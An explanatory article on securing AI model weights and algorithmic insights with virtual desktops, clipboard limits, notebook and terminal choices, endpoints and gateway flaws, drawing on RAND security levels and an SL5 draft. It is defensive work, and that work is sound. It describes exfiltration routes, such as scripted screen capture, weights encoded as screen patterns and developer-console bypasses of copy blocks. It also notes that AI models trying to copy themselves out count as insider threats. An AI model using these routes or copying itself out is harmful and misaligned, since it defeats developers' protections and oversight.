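# Virtual desktops and clipboard restrictions for researchers working with protected AI model weights

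## What a virtual desktop does inside a weight enclave

A virtual desktop runs on a remote server while its user works from their own screen, keyboard and mouse. Universities and statistical agencies use virtual desktops to let researchers analyse data that has to stay where it is. AI developers have a similar problem with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, points out that anyone holding a leading model's weight file can run and adapt the model without doing any research of their own. Developers therefore want the weights locked away, but their own researchers need to open them to find out what is going wrong inside.

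On an ordinary morning, one of those researchers logs in from her laptop, and a second desktop appears in a window. There she opens a notebook (a document that mixes code with its results) to work with last night's checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. The checkpoint won't load. A two-line error gives the name of a layer, the expected size and the actual size. A colleague would probably spot the cause in seconds, so she copies the error and tries to paste it into the chat program on her laptop. The paste produces a lunch address she copied an hour ago, because the error text never reached the laptop's clipboard.

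Nothing has broken. The laptop and the remote desktop each have a clipboard, and the channel that can join them, clipboard redirection, is closed in the outbound direction, meaning out of the protected network. (Inbound means into it. Administrators can allow or block each direction.)

The two lines of the error message contain no weights, but they might reveal algorithmic insights, which is Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' term for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. A layer's name and dimensions, for example, can reveal part of a model's design. Some insights fit in a few lines of pseudocode or a remark at a party, so they lack the "size defense", in RAND's phrase, that weights have. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Copying it out through a clipboard would take two million pastes of a megabyte each, while the error message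 takes only one paste.

The protected network in this story is a weight enclave. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft on defending AI developers against the most capable states, uses the term for an isolated subnetwork that holds the protected models and every system that needs direct access to them. These include systems for training, running and fine-tuning a model, and for interpretability research, which studies the model's inner workings. The draft prohibits interactive coding environments inside enclaves, so the notebook above would break its rules. The laptop is the endpoint, the device from which the researcher connects. RAND's 2024 report on weight security had already called for keeping weights on servers and off laptops, a practice that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit with eliminating whole categories of attack on endpoints.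 A virtual desktop is one way to do this while still giving researchers a screen to work at.

### How a session runs

The University of Vermont (UVM) runs an enclave for sensitive data, and its login process is a fair example of what users go through. According to UVM's *Secure Enclave Instance Quick Start Guide*, the researcher first connects to the university's VPN, an encrypted tunnel into its network, then opens a client program and accepts the terms of access. The researcher logs in with a university account and a second factor, picks an enclave from a list, and gets a Windows desktop after a wait of up to several minutes the first time.

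More happens behind the login window. Microsoft documents the sequence for Azure Virtual Desktop, its commercial service, and in outline it goes like this:

1. An identity service authenticates the user and returns a token. The client program presents the token and receives a signed list of the desktops that this user may open.
2. The user picks one. The client opens an encrypted connection to a gateway, a server that stands between users and the remote machines.
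3. The gateway validates the request and asks a broker to set up the connection. The broker identifies the right machine and contacts it over a channel that the machine itself opened when it started up.
4. The remote machine connects outward to the same gateway.
5. The gateway relays data between the two sides. A second layer of encryption, nested inside the first, runs all the way from the client to the remote machine.

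In step 4, the desktop starts the connection, rather than the user's side as one might expect, so it doesn't have to accept incoming connections. Other designs get a similar effect by accepting outside connections in only one place. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that the Alan Turing Institute in London developed for sensitive research data, with tiers from 0 for open data to 4 for data that states might try to steal. From Tier 2 upward, only the remote-desktop access nodes accept connections from outside the environment. A weight enclave with no external network connection could not use Microsoft's cloud for any of this, so it would have to run its own gateway and broker to do the same jobs.

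During a session, the remote machine sends mostly pictures and the local device sends mostly keystrokes. Microsoft's *Graphics encoding over the Remote Desktop Protocol* explains that the remote machine draws the desktop, encodes each frame and sends it to the local device. With this method, called pixel streaming, the local device receives compressed images of the text on the remote screen but never the text itself. If the researcher opened a notebook in a local browser instead, the device would receive the text. When the researcher presses a key, the keystroke travels to the remote machine, the notebook there changes, and the remote machine sends back a new picture.

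The heavy computing can run on a separate machine from the desktop. *Use Cases for High Performance Research Desktops* (Henschel, Lindemann and colleagues, 2024) describes Linux desktops that three universities keep next to their supercomputers. At Indiana University, some users start a notebook on a compute node through the job queue and open it in a web browser on the remote desktop, so the data never moves to the user's own machine. Users at Indiana and at Lund University can also disconnect and return to the same open windows up to seven days later. Similarly, in a weight enclave, a notebook process on a machine with AI accelerators could load the checkpoint, and a nearby desktop could show the results. The user's laptop would only display images and pass on input.

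The image stream carries data out of the enclave, so anything the researcher can read on screen has already left as a picture. UVM's guide tells users that they cannot take screenshots of the enclave desktop or share it in a Teams meeting, but a person can still retype two lines of an error message into a chat.

### The side channels

A remote-desktop connection can carry more than pictures and keystrokes. Microsoft's *Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP) bandwidth requirements* explains that RDP combines separate virtual channels for graphics, input, printing and device sharing into a single data channel. Because that channel is encrypted, a firewall on the path can't block the clipboard while letting the picture through. Whoever runs the session has to close each extra channel in the session's settings.

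The table lists the main settings from Microsoft's *Supported RDP properties*, with their default values.

| Side channel | What it makes available | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Clipboard | The local clipboard, in the remote session | Off |
| Drives | Local fixed, removable and network drives | None |
| Printers | Printers attached to the endpoint | Off |
| USB devices | Supported USB hardware, at a low level | None |
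| Media devices | Digital cameras and similar devices that hold files | All |
| Audio out | Sound from the session, played on the endpoint | On |
| Audio in | The endpoint's microphone | Off |
| Webcams | Local video cameras | None |
| Serial ports | Older hardware connections on the endpoint | On |
| Smart cards | Card readers used for login | On |
| Location | The endpoint's location | Off |

The defaults don't follow any single principle of caution. The obvious routes for copying files (clipboard, drives, printers) start closed, while media devices, serial ports and audio output start open. Audio can carry files, as it did for decades with modems. These defaults don't mean that a given enclave leaks, but "we turned off copy and paste" describes only one row of the table, and two organisations with the same software can have quite different arrangements.

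Where a setting is stored also matters. In Azure Virtual Desktop, an administrator sets these properties for a whole pool of machines. For a connection to a single remote PC, Microsoft puts them in the connection's configuration file. If that file is on the researcher's laptop and the remote machine enforces no restrictions of its own, the researcher can edit it.

Researchers still need to move files in and out. UVM blocks the copying of files, text and images to and from the local machine, including USB and DVD drives, and sends incoming data through Globus, a separate transfer service. For outgoing results, secure environments commonly add a release review, in which a person or program checks a file before it may leave.

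### Where the evidence comes from

AI laboratories publish little about how they configure these virtual desktops and their restrictions. Most of the published material comes from people who run trusted research environments. *Frequently Asked Questions* from SATRE, a British specification for such environments, defines one as a computing environment where researchers work on sensitive data, and which has security measures and control over who gets access built into it. Under SATRE, the environment also includes the rules and procedures around the computers. Trusted research environments are also called "secure data environments" or "data safe havens".

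In these environments, approved users bring their code to the data, and only outputs that have passed a risk check can leave. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), which proposes such environments for hazardous biological data used in AI training, says operators usually organise their controls under the "Five Safes": people, projects, data, settings and outputs. Statistical agencies run a strict version. According to *It does what it says on the tin* (2026), a paper on synthetic data, their analysts work without internet access and can take results away only after staff have checked them for disclosure risk. The paper also calls such an environment a difficult place to work because it makes it harder to interpret data with colleagues.

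This record is useful because it is large and because the operators have much more reason to be open than an AI company guarding a commercial lead. In the United States alone, the Census Bureau's research data centers support hundreds of projects a year across 37 secure locations (*The Accountability Paradox*, 2025). Arenas and colleagues argue that research institutions must tell funders and the public what data they hold, and so have to assume that an adversary knows how they protect it. More than 60 organisations helped to write SATRE, which encourages operators to score themselves against it and publish the result. Scotland's national and regional safe havens have done so, and the Turing Institute releases the code that builds its own environment.

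Trusted research environments and AI computing are also moving closer together. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (2026) describes a plan to run a trusted research environment on an AI supercomputer, with a proxy mediating between an access network and an isolated one. Still, hospital records and model weights differ in ways that affect what the track record of these environments can prove about protecting weights.

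The most obvious difference between model weights and patient data is size, which favours the AI developer. Thiergart and colleagues propose a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave, assuming that the models are far larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. The draft gives no figures, but at an invented limit of 100 kilobytes a second, the two-terabyte model from earlier would take about 230 days to get out, while a ten-megabyte table of patients would take under two minutes. Leaking a single row of that table might be a serious breach, whereas a few thousand weights out of a trillion are of little use. The clipboard block therefore protects the sensitive data itself in a health environment, but in a weight enclave it does more to protect algorithmic insights, since even a small fragment of one can do damage, as with patient records. Evidence about stopping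 small leaks should apply fairly well to insights, but much less to the theft of a whole model.

The attackers differ too. Arenas and colleagues expected most datasets to fall at Tier 3 or below. They designed Tier 3 to defend against competent hackers and most criminals, and explicitly left out states, which are included only at Tier 4. The SL5 draft starts with states, and with operations comparable to a thousand experts working for years on a budget of up to a billion dollars. It also treats AI models that try to copy themselves out as insider threats, though this version has no measures specific to them. A health environment that has run for ten years without a known theft has probably never faced attackers like these, so its record is weak evidence of how it would hold up against them.

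Much of the record concerns what Arenas and colleagues call workaround breach, in which a well-meaning researcher gets round a rule to make the work easier, for instance by copying a dataset to a personal device. They name it as one of the two main risks at Tier 2. Deadlines can motivate such workarounds, and many people in AI laboratories work under them.

AI laboratories also have users who are very good with computers. Henschel and colleagues report that Indiana University's secure enclave served people who wanted graphical statistics programs such as SPSS, SAS and RStudio, and a disabled clipboard may well be enough to stop many of them from copying data out. Someone who writes training code for a living could script the remote desktop to page through a file while a program on the laptop records the window. Arenas and colleagues designed for users they called "relatively technically able",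 and concluded that complete protection against scripted screen capture is impossible. They still recommended inconvenience barriers, even some that are not hard to get round, because they expected these, along with training, to deter a colleague who was about to take a shortcut without thinking.

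## Deciding whether researchers should have an interactive desktop

The researcher whose checkpoint would not load was using a virtual desktop. Her employer could instead have let her reach the weights from an ordinary laptop, made her go to a guarded room to use the desktop, or refused interactive access and accepted only finished programs from her.

A researcher would probably fix a faulty checkpoint fastest on an ordinary laptop, where she has her usual tools and can paste the error to a colleague. But anyone who breaks into that laptop can use the same tools and copy data out just as easily. A locked-down virtual desktop keeps most of the speed, because she can still change a line, run it and look at the result, and it blocks the obvious ways to move files out. A secure room adds guards, who can check what people carry in and out, and removes any network path from the weights to her home,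 but she and any colleague she wants to ask must travel to it. Without interactive access, she writes her program elsewhere, someone tests and approves it, and a machine in the enclave runs it and returns a limited result. A thief with her password could then do very little, but debugging would be slower, because she usually needs one result before she can decide what to try next, and she would have to wait for each one.

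Strict controls can also weaken security if researchers work around them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) mentions that researchers may copy weights to a separate server in order to use them, and recommends that companies prevent such copies or search for them regularly. The enclave doesn't protect these copies, so giving researchers an approved workspace they can tolerate can improve security as well as productivity.

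### What the security levels allow

RAND sorts defences by the attacker they should stop, from Security Level 1 (SL1), for amateurs, to SL5, for the few operations that the most capable states prioritise most. It interviewed 32 experts, many of them from AI companies and national security agencies, and listed the measures each level would probably require. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it. A company can use the levels to estimate how much protection its measures are likely to provide, but they don't specify which models need which level.

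In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, defining five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) to protect against the same five classes of attacker. A company protects its weights first and adds the insight measures on top, but the two levels need not match, so it might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. The table shows the parts of both schemes that most affect a researcher's access.

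| Level | Attackers | How staff reach the weights | Added for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access-controlled, logged storage | Monitoring software on key devices |
| 2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | On servers only, from the internal network or a VPN | Sharing only within the teams that need to know |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Hardened interfaces, with no direct reading of weight files | No personal devices; limits on clipboards and screenshots |
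| 4 | Most state operations | From outside, only through special-purpose hardware | Remote work only from approved fixed locations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | In person on an isolated network, except for production | No remote work |

A virtual desktop fits comfortably at SL2, where the whole relevant development team may have access as long as the weights stay on servers. But SL2 offers no defence against insiders. SL3 does, and there even authorised users lose direct read access, because anyone who can read a weight file can copy it. RAND suggests three replacements:

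- The researcher calls functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. One might run inputs through the model and return the final layer's output. A function that returned any single weight on request would fail, because a loop could collect them all.
- The researcher runs any code she likes on a server with a strict limit on output, for example 400 kilobytes an hour, or a personal quota of a gigabyte a month.
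- The researcher works on an isolated machine or network, with no limit on code or output, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

A notebook on a streamed desktop satisfies none of these conditions. It runs arbitrary code, the stream of images could use up 400 kilobytes in under a second, and the desktop depends on a network connection. RAND lets security teams approve other interfaces, so a company could add this one, but it would have to justify the decision itself. RAND concedes that popular debugging and interpretability software also fails, because it gives full access to the weights.

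The monthly quota gives less protection than it seems to. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts in RAND's example could remove a one-terabyte model in 20 months. But thieves might need only a compressed copy or part of the model, so RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. On that assumption, the attacker could remove enough in two months.

From SL4 up, a remote notebook cannot reach the weights, because the hardware between them and the outside world cannot run arbitrary code. That hardware offers only a simple service for querying the model or, where necessary, training it. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about much of this. Some thought limits on output were very useful and compatible with normal work, while others expected them to fail as security and seriously harm research. They also disagreed about how many people should have access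 to the weights, and some insisted on the low tens.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found the same dispute two years later. Their participants mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary and reduced productivity, but disagreed about whether the protection justified the loss. The 20 workshop participants included four people with expertise in security engineering and one with expertise in AI research, so these judgements about productivity come mainly from the people who would write the rules.

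A virtual desktop helps protect insights by letting code and notes stay on central servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to centralise insights as far as they can. But someone sitting behind a researcher on a train can still read a training trick off her screen. Shoulder surfing is one of the six attack routes that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added to the original list, and it is probably one reason the higher insight levels restrict where people may work.

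### The ban on live coding

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the top of this scale, and its ban on interactive coding is part of a broader rule about code. Every program must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it enters an enclave. The AI accelerators check for that signature before they run anything, and code just typed into a notebook cell has none. Thiergart and colleagues also worry about "composition attacks", in which an intruder combines approved operations, each harmless alone, to leak data. People use interactive sessions to combine operations in ways that nobody planned, so banning them is a fairly natural response to that worry.

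Researchers can still improvise in the wider SL5 Network, which surrounds the enclaves and has no connection to the outside world. The draft allows code to run there without a full human review, if it runs in confined machines with few privileges. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind AI models that write and run research experiments themselves. The wider network can also hold lower-risk models, so a human researcher could have a notebook and a smaller model for trying out ideas.

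Interpretability research on the protected weights would continue, since it is one of the jobs the draft assigns to enclaves. A researcher could run an established probe over a million prompts, or compare two checkpoints with a signed tool. Even the checkpoint error described earlier would hardly be a problem, because a signed loading program can print the expected and actual sizes and stop. But she could not attach a debugger to a stalled training job. Nor could she do interpretability work in which she sees on a chart that one layer is behaving strangely, switches part of it off to see what changes, and gets a new idea from the result.

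How much this slows research depends on how long testing and signing take, and the draft gives no figure. If an investigation needs twenty successive edits, ten minutes of automated checks per edit would add a little over three hours of waiting, which is bearable, but a day per edit would add nearly three weeks. RAND recommends at least 24 hours of review at SL4 for changes to the code of the weight interface, though not for research code. Checks thorough enough to stop a state intelligence service seem more likely to take a day than ten minutes.

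Signed tools with adjustable settings would help, since a researcher could pick a different layer or set of prompts without writing new code. But the settings can't be too flexible. RAND points out that an engineer could extract the weights through code that runs the model with any loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors) and returns the score. The researcher could also develop a method on a small model outside the secure environment and submit only the finished version. That should work for many techniques, but not for studying a fault that appears only in the large model. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether their mechanisms for controlling code are feasible for interpretability or training.

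The wording bans coding environments, so it would seem to allow a desktop that only let researchers view charts from signed tools, if the desktop's image stream could leave the enclave.

### Secure rooms and stripped-down laptops

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, from Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, approached the question through outside audits. In January 2024 a model leaked from the French company Mistral, reportedly through an employee of another company that had received the full weights. Volkov and colleagues argue that the obvious response, letting outsiders only send prompts to a model, ruins the audit, because interpretability work is almost impossible without gradients, which measure how small changes inside a model affect its output.

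They propose two ways to give auditors fuller access anyway. One is a secure reading room, like those that intelligence and nuclear organisations use, where people hand over their phones and belongings at the door and then work as they please. The milder option is a laptop with no USB ports, printer output or external display connection, and an operating system that can only authenticate the user and open a tunnel to the company's research system. The company can watch for odd behaviour and lock the laptop remotely. The auditor could still memorise secrets, but only as fast as a person can.

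Such a laptop would work well with a virtual desktop, because together they restrict both the endpoint and the session. Scripted screen capture is easy on a normal computer but much harder on a machine that runs one program and has nowhere to send a recording. A company's own staff could use these laptops as easily as auditors could.

Volkov and colleagues present their proposal as opinion, and its weakest part is their belief that secure rooms would give a lot of security for a small investment, particularly if auditors could borrow existing rooms at universities. In a footnote, they ask how a secure room would affect an auditor's productivity ("By 20%? By a factor of 2? Factor of 10?") and leave the answer to future work. With a range that wide, it is hard to say that the investment would be small. A 20% loss would add two or three days to a two-week audit, while a tenfold loss would stretch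 it to twenty weeks. A company's own researchers would work this way all year, so even a twofold loss would halve their annual output.

### How much data a screen carries

RAND estimates that a researcher can read at most about 100 bits a second. The image stream for a sharp, responsive desktop might use 10 megabits a second, which is 100,000 times as much. The calculations that follow are illustrative and assume that streams run at that full rate and that the model is one terabyte.

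At ten megabits a second, a desktop session sends a researcher 36 gigabytes in an eight-hour day, or 108 gigabytes if it runs for 24 hours. A hundred researchers receive 3.6 terabytes in a working day, so normal use sends more than three times the model's size in data out of the enclave daily.

Real desktops send less than this because a still screen needs few updates. Image compression would also garble some of the data a thief hid in the picture. But a malicious program on the desktop could fill the screen with changing patterns that encode the weights, and a program on the endpoint could record and decode them. The network traffic would look like ordinary encrypted video.

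This is hard to reconcile with the hardware cap on outbound data that Thiergart and colleagues propose. They set no number for the cap, but the invented limit of 100 kilobytes a second used earlier is about a twelfth of one researcher's stream. RAND would limit output at SL4 to, for example, 5% of the size of the weights per year, and at SL5 to 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network. For a one-terabyte model, the SL4 limit is 50 gigabytes a year. A single stream would use up 50 gigabytes in about eleven hours, so one researcher could have about a day and a half of work at her desktop each year at SL4, or each month at SL5. A ten-terabyte model would raise the SL4 allowance to about fourteen working days a year, still for one person.

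A cap that leaves room for a hundred desktops therefore gives the weights almost no protection, since a rate limiter only counts bytes and cannot distinguish an image of a chart from an image that encodes weights. Trusted research environments show that people can do research through streamed desktops, but not how to combine those desktops with a useful limit on outbound data. The same desktop stream could carry a ten-megabyte table of patients in eight seconds, so no cap that left the desktop usable could have protected the table.

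The developer could lower the stream rate, but at one megabit a second, a hundred researchers would still receive 360 gigabytes a day. To stay within 50 gigabytes over a month of 22 working days, each stream would have to average about 6 kilobits a second, which is enough for text in a terminal but far too little for a graphical desktop.

Putting the desktops outside the enclave works better. The researcher's desktop then runs on a server in the wider network, so its screen images don't cross the enclave boundary, and only the results of her jobs do. Thiergart and colleagues suggest shrinking results before they leave, for instance by aggregating them or by removing the reasoning text that a model produces before its answer. At 400 kilobytes an hour, RAND's example for SL3, she could still receive four 100-kilobyte charts each hour, and a summary statistic takes only a few bytes. The drawback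 is that her notebook can't access the weights directly and can only send requests to approved programs that can. Under the SL5 draft, she would also have to work in a hardened room, because every access point to the wider network must be in one, but the room could be in a city office far from the data centre.

For work that requires live access, the developer can seat researchers inside the protected facility, so that the screen image travels over a short cable and never reaches the boundary. RAND allows this kind of isolated room at SL3, for no more than 50 people, and it seems a sensible supplement to outside desktops for a company at that level. Live notebooks would still be prohibited under the SL5 draft, which bans coding environments inside the enclave wherever the user sits.

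### What the laboratories have said

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, which are safeguards for more capable models. It described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people must authorise access to model weights, and only approved programs may run on endpoints. Anthropic had also begun to restrict data leaving the environments that hold the weights, and called these limits preliminary. In its report on the safeguards, Anthropic expected the first implementation to be imperfect and hoped to improve it quickly.

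People outside the company can't tell from these controls alone what a researcher sees once two people have approved her access. It could be a notebook, a terminal or a form for submitting jobs. The outbound limits are a better clue, because a company that restricts outbound data and also streams desktops from the same environment has to account for the arithmetic above, perhaps by setting a high limit.

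Thiergart and colleagues thank security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, for contributing to the SL5 draft, and note that this does not imply endorsement. The two companies presumably know about the proposed ban on live coding, but the acknowledgement is not evidence that either has adopted it.

In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. Thiergart noted that none of this was public. If this estimate is right, many of these developers are at the point where a live notebook on a streamed desktop no longer fits the interfaces that RAND suggests, and they have to either justify it as an extra option or replace it.

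## Choosing between a streamed desktop, a browser notebook and a terminal

A company that allows live notebooks near its weights still has to decide how researchers will access the notebooks. A researcher could work on a streamed desktop, open the notebook in her laptop's own browser, or type commands in a terminal. All three let her run code and read the results, but each sends different data to her laptop, which determines whether the company can stop her from copying it.

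Suppose a researcher wants to copy a two-line error message about a checkpoint that wouldn't load. On a streamed desktop, her laptop receives only a picture of the message, so it has no text to copy unless clipboard redirection transfers it. If she opens the notebook in her local browser, the notebook server sends the message as text. If she connects by SSH (secure shell, the standard way to get a command line on a remote machine), the text goes to a terminal program on her laptop. With the local browser or SSH, the message is on her laptop before she selects it, so she can copy it like a sentence from a news article.

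When a researcher opens a 3,000-line training script in a browser notebook, the server sends the whole file to her local browser, although her screen shows perhaps 60 lines. A streamed desktop sends a picture of those 60 lines, and sends the others only if she scrolls to them. This isn't a strong barrier, since scripted screen capture at one screen a second would collect the whole file in under a minute, but she would have to do it deliberately.

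### Why a notebook page can't prevent copying

In the forum post *Seeking Advice on Hardening JupyterLab 4.4.8 for Data Leakage Prevention (DLP)*, an administrator described a private network where analysts could reach a highly sensitive data store only through JupyterLab, the browser interface of the open-source notebook project Jupyter. Policy prohibited moving any data from the store to the analysts' own machines. Turning off downloads had been easy, but analysts could still copy text from a notebook cell or the terminal. The administrator asked whether a custom extension could intercept the keystrokes and mouse clicks used for copying.

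The only person who replied warned that any "semi-motivated bad actor" could open the browser's developer console and work on the page directly. JupyterLab's interface is a program that the server sends to the analyst's browser, so it runs on the analyst's own computer. An extension that blocked copying would run there too, and the analyst could pause it, change it, or read the text from the browser's copy of the page.

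Jupyter's current documentation offers no way to stop users copying text from a terminal. According to Jupyter's *Terminals*, Ctrl+C copies selected text on most systems, and holding Shift while right-clicking opens the browser's own copy menu. Administrators can turn off pasting with Ctrl+V for people whose text editor needs that shortcut, but the instructions include no matching switch for copying. Jupyter's *Managing plugins* gives a one-line command that removes the download entry from the file browser's menu, but Jupyter's *Extensions* notes that the browser still loads the code of a disabled extension. Jupyter's *Working with Files* labels the switches for uploads a "UI-Only Restriction" because a user's own program can still send files straight to the server. Hiding the download entry presumably has the same weakness.

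Commercial notebook services have similar gaps. Microsoft documents one such service with separate switches for downloading results, exporting notebooks and copying data from results tables. The copying switch covers only those tables, so it doesn't ban copying in general.

Restrictions on the server are firmer, because users don't control it. A list of ideas on the Jupyter forum, *[Request for Implementations] Disabling downloads from a JupyterHub*, includes a filter that sends the browser only genuine notebook files, and a speed limit that makes large downloads intolerably slow without affecting ordinary work. The speed limit would protect a terabyte of weights better than it would protect a page of code. The filter works only if users can't edit the server's software, and Jupyter advises administrators to run the server in an environment that users can't modify, with their notebook code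 in a separate one. Even then, the filter would let through a notebook containing anything a cell had printed, such as a configuration file.

The public notebook service mybinder.org limits the speed of its users' connections. In the same discussion, someone involved with the service said they had once tested whether the limits worked as the team believed and concluded "probably not", though the tests may have been at fault.

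Michael, answering a similar question on a Jupyter mailing list, recommended giving up on detailed control and focusing on logs, training and clear accountability. That is reasonable advice for an employer managing its own staff, but if someone used a stolen account, the logs would mainly help the company work out what it had lost.

All of this applies to model weights as much as to health data, because browsers and terminals handle all text the same way. In practice it matters most for algorithmic insights, which are small enough to copy out of a notebook cell.

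### Moving the browser to the remote side

SATRE requires operators to block copying out through the system clipboard. It also allows JupyterLab and terminals as workspaces, alongside virtual desktops. Operators have little control over a browser on the researcher's laptop, so the dependable way to offer JupyterLab while blocking copying is to run the browser on the virtual desktop. The notebook server sends text to that browser, and the desktop sends the laptop a picture of the browser window.

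The researcher can still copy from the notebook into an editor or a terminal on the same desktop, because they share its clipboard. But the notebook responds more slowly than a local page would.

Some of Indiana University's supercomputer users already work this way, and Henschel and colleagues call the arrangement straightforward. They also describe a variant in which the browser runs on the compute node and only its window appears on the desktop. But they designed their desktops for convenience, and ThinLinc, the remote-access software they know best, has a feature for easily moving files between the desktop and the user's own machine. An enclave with this design would need that feature turned off.

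A streamed desktop can look like a browser notebook, because the researcher may also view it in a local browser. Apache Guacamole, an open-source gateway, displays remote desktops in an ordinary web page. LSC-SDE's *Computing Interfaces* describes a research environment that offers tools such as RStudio and disables the clipboard entirely for connections through Guacamole. To tell which arrangement is in use, the researcher can use the browser's find command to search for a word visible on the screen. If the browser is showing only a picture of the desktop, it won't find the word.

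Arenas and colleagues barred SSH from Tier 2 upward because it makes copying files and opening tunnels to other services very convenient. They did so even though some of their users preferred a command line and a graphical desktop adds complexity. They thought that a restricted shell, used from a managed device on a managed network, could be about as safe as a remote desktop, but in 2019 they found the methods for blocking the copying commands too unreliable to recommend. Even with those commands blocked, a researcher can use a simpler method, which is to print a file to the screen and have the terminal program on her laptop save everything it receives.

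EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, avoids this by offering SSH through Guacamole. The gateway runs the terminal and sends a picture of it to the user's browser, as it would with a desktop. EPCC's *Safe Haven Services Access* states that copy and paste, file transfer and connection sharing are off for every connection. Operators have to turn copying off themselves, because Guacamole passes copied text to the user by default. Keeper, whose access software builds on Guacamole, documents separate settings that disable copying and pasting in an SSH session.

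EPCC's users have to use the terminal, because they must change their passwords at first login and can do so only there. Many AI researchers would probably choose it anyway. A company could give them a command line this way without sending the text to their laptops.

Whichever session the company chooses, it has to close the other routes to the same machine. *Integrating Research and Engineering Studio in Trusted Research Environments built on AWS*, by Raman, Samal and colleagues, describes an Amazon product with three separate controls: one for the clipboard and file transfer in the desktop session, one for the file browser in the web portal, and one for SSH. If an administrator restricted only the desktop session, researchers could still download files from the portal. Similarly, opening the notebook in a browser on the virtual desktop gives little protection if the researcher's laptop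 can also connect directly to the notebook server.

### What the endpoint adds

Arenas and colleagues allow open devices, on which the researcher has administrator rights, up to Tier 2. Above that, they require managed devices, on which she doesn't have those rights by default. A managed laptop can leave the office, but it can't access Tier 3 and 4 environments while it is away.

Researchers can still install packages, compile programs and run them on a managed device in this sense. On Windows, for instance, an ordinary program can record the screen without administrator rights, so managing the device would not by itself stop a researcher from writing a screen recorder. Management mainly makes it harder for an outsider's software to get onto the machine and take control.

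A thin client is a small computer that stores almost nothing and runs little besides the remote-desktop program. It resembles the stripped-down laptop that Volkov and colleagues proposed for auditors, but stays on a desk. Because it has no general-purpose software, a thief has few places to install a recorder and the researcher has nowhere to paste copied material.

Arenas and colleagues doubted that giving researchers a managed device solely for connecting to secure environments would be worth the cost and lost productivity. Cost is a much weaker objection for an AI company, because a few hundred thin clients would be a trivial expense beside its computing budget. The productivity objection still holds, since researchers would have a second machine on their desks and would have to retype anything they wanted to move between the two.

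An isolated browser runs on a server or in a disposable virtual machine and, in the designs relevant here, sends the user's device pictures of web pages. Companies usually buy one to keep malicious websites away from staff laptops. When researchers open a notebook through it, it also keeps the notebook's text off the laptop, much like a streamed desktop with a single window. The company has to disable copying, downloading and printing, just as it would on a streamed desktop. It could also have researchers do their everyday browsing in an isolated browser, to make it harder for a hostile page to reach the remote-desktop program on the same laptop.

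These measures make a compromise less likely, but a compromised laptop can still do harm. Malware on it can record every image in the session and every key the researcher presses, including her password. It can't read a file that stays closed on the remote machine, but if it can also send keystrokes, it can open the file or type in a program that displays the weights as images. Pixel streaming therefore limits the attacker to what the researcher's account can display, which is a great deal if the account has a live notebook.

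A second login factor gives limited protection against malware, which can wait until the researcher has logged in. At EPCC, for example, a code sent by text message gives access to the gateways for up to 24 hours. Users must still enter their passwords during that time, but the malware could have recorded them. For weights, it would make sense to require a fresh confirmation on a separate device before a notebook can load a checkpoint.

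### The gateway as a way in

Streamed desktops, browser notebooks and terminals all need a server that accepts researchers' connections. That server has to respond to people before they log in, so a flaw in it can let an attacker in without a stolen laptop or password. Citrix's NetScaler Gateway, which organisations use to provide remote access to desktops and applications, needed urgent fixes at least twice in 2026.

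On 23 March, Citrix disclosed a flaw that exposed parts of the gateway's memory. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned in *Critical Vulnerability in NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* (2026) that an attacker with no account could obtain passwords or session tokens, the codes that identify a user who has already logged in. The flaw affected appliances that served as an identity provider, which confirms users' identities to other systems. Another flaw disclosed the same day could put one user into another's session, which would be serious in an enclave where permissions differ between projects.

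In March, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, told administrators in *Security Advisory 2026-003* (2026) to save a snapshot of the appliance as evidence, install the update and then end every active session, because the update alone would not stop attackers from reusing stolen tokens. There was no public evidence of attacks at the time. A week later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the memory flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Citrix security advisory (AV26-267)* (2026).

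The flaw that Citrix disclosed on 19 August was more direct because it let attackers bypass the login. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Vulnerability in NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* (2026) reported on 7 September that attackers were already using it. Citrix's security bulletin lists the repaired releases as 14.1-73.32 and 13.1-63.21, with separate updates for government-certified versions. According to CERT-EU, the flaw affected most recent versions only where the gateway used SAML, a standard that lets a separate identity service log users in. Organisations often adopt SAML to bring all their logins under one system with a second factor, but the second factor doesn't help if an attacker can bypass the login.

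CISA's listing in March came seven days after disclosure, and Singapore's warning in August came 19 days after. A company that installed updates once a month could have been exposed both times. An AI developer that runs the same product as a hospital faces the same risk. But fast updates protect mainly against attackers who learn of a flaw when it is disclosed, and the states that an SL5 enclave must withstand may know of it earlier.

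The company therefore needs protection that doesn't depend on the gateway being secure. EPCC accepts connections only from approved institutional networks, so most of the internet can't reach the login page. It also requires a separate login at the project desktop, so someone who got past the gateway would still need another password. An attacker who fully controlled the gateway might record that password when the next researcher typed it. The nested encryption in Microsoft's design would make this harder, because the gateway can't read the traffic it relays.

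### Comparison and acceptance test

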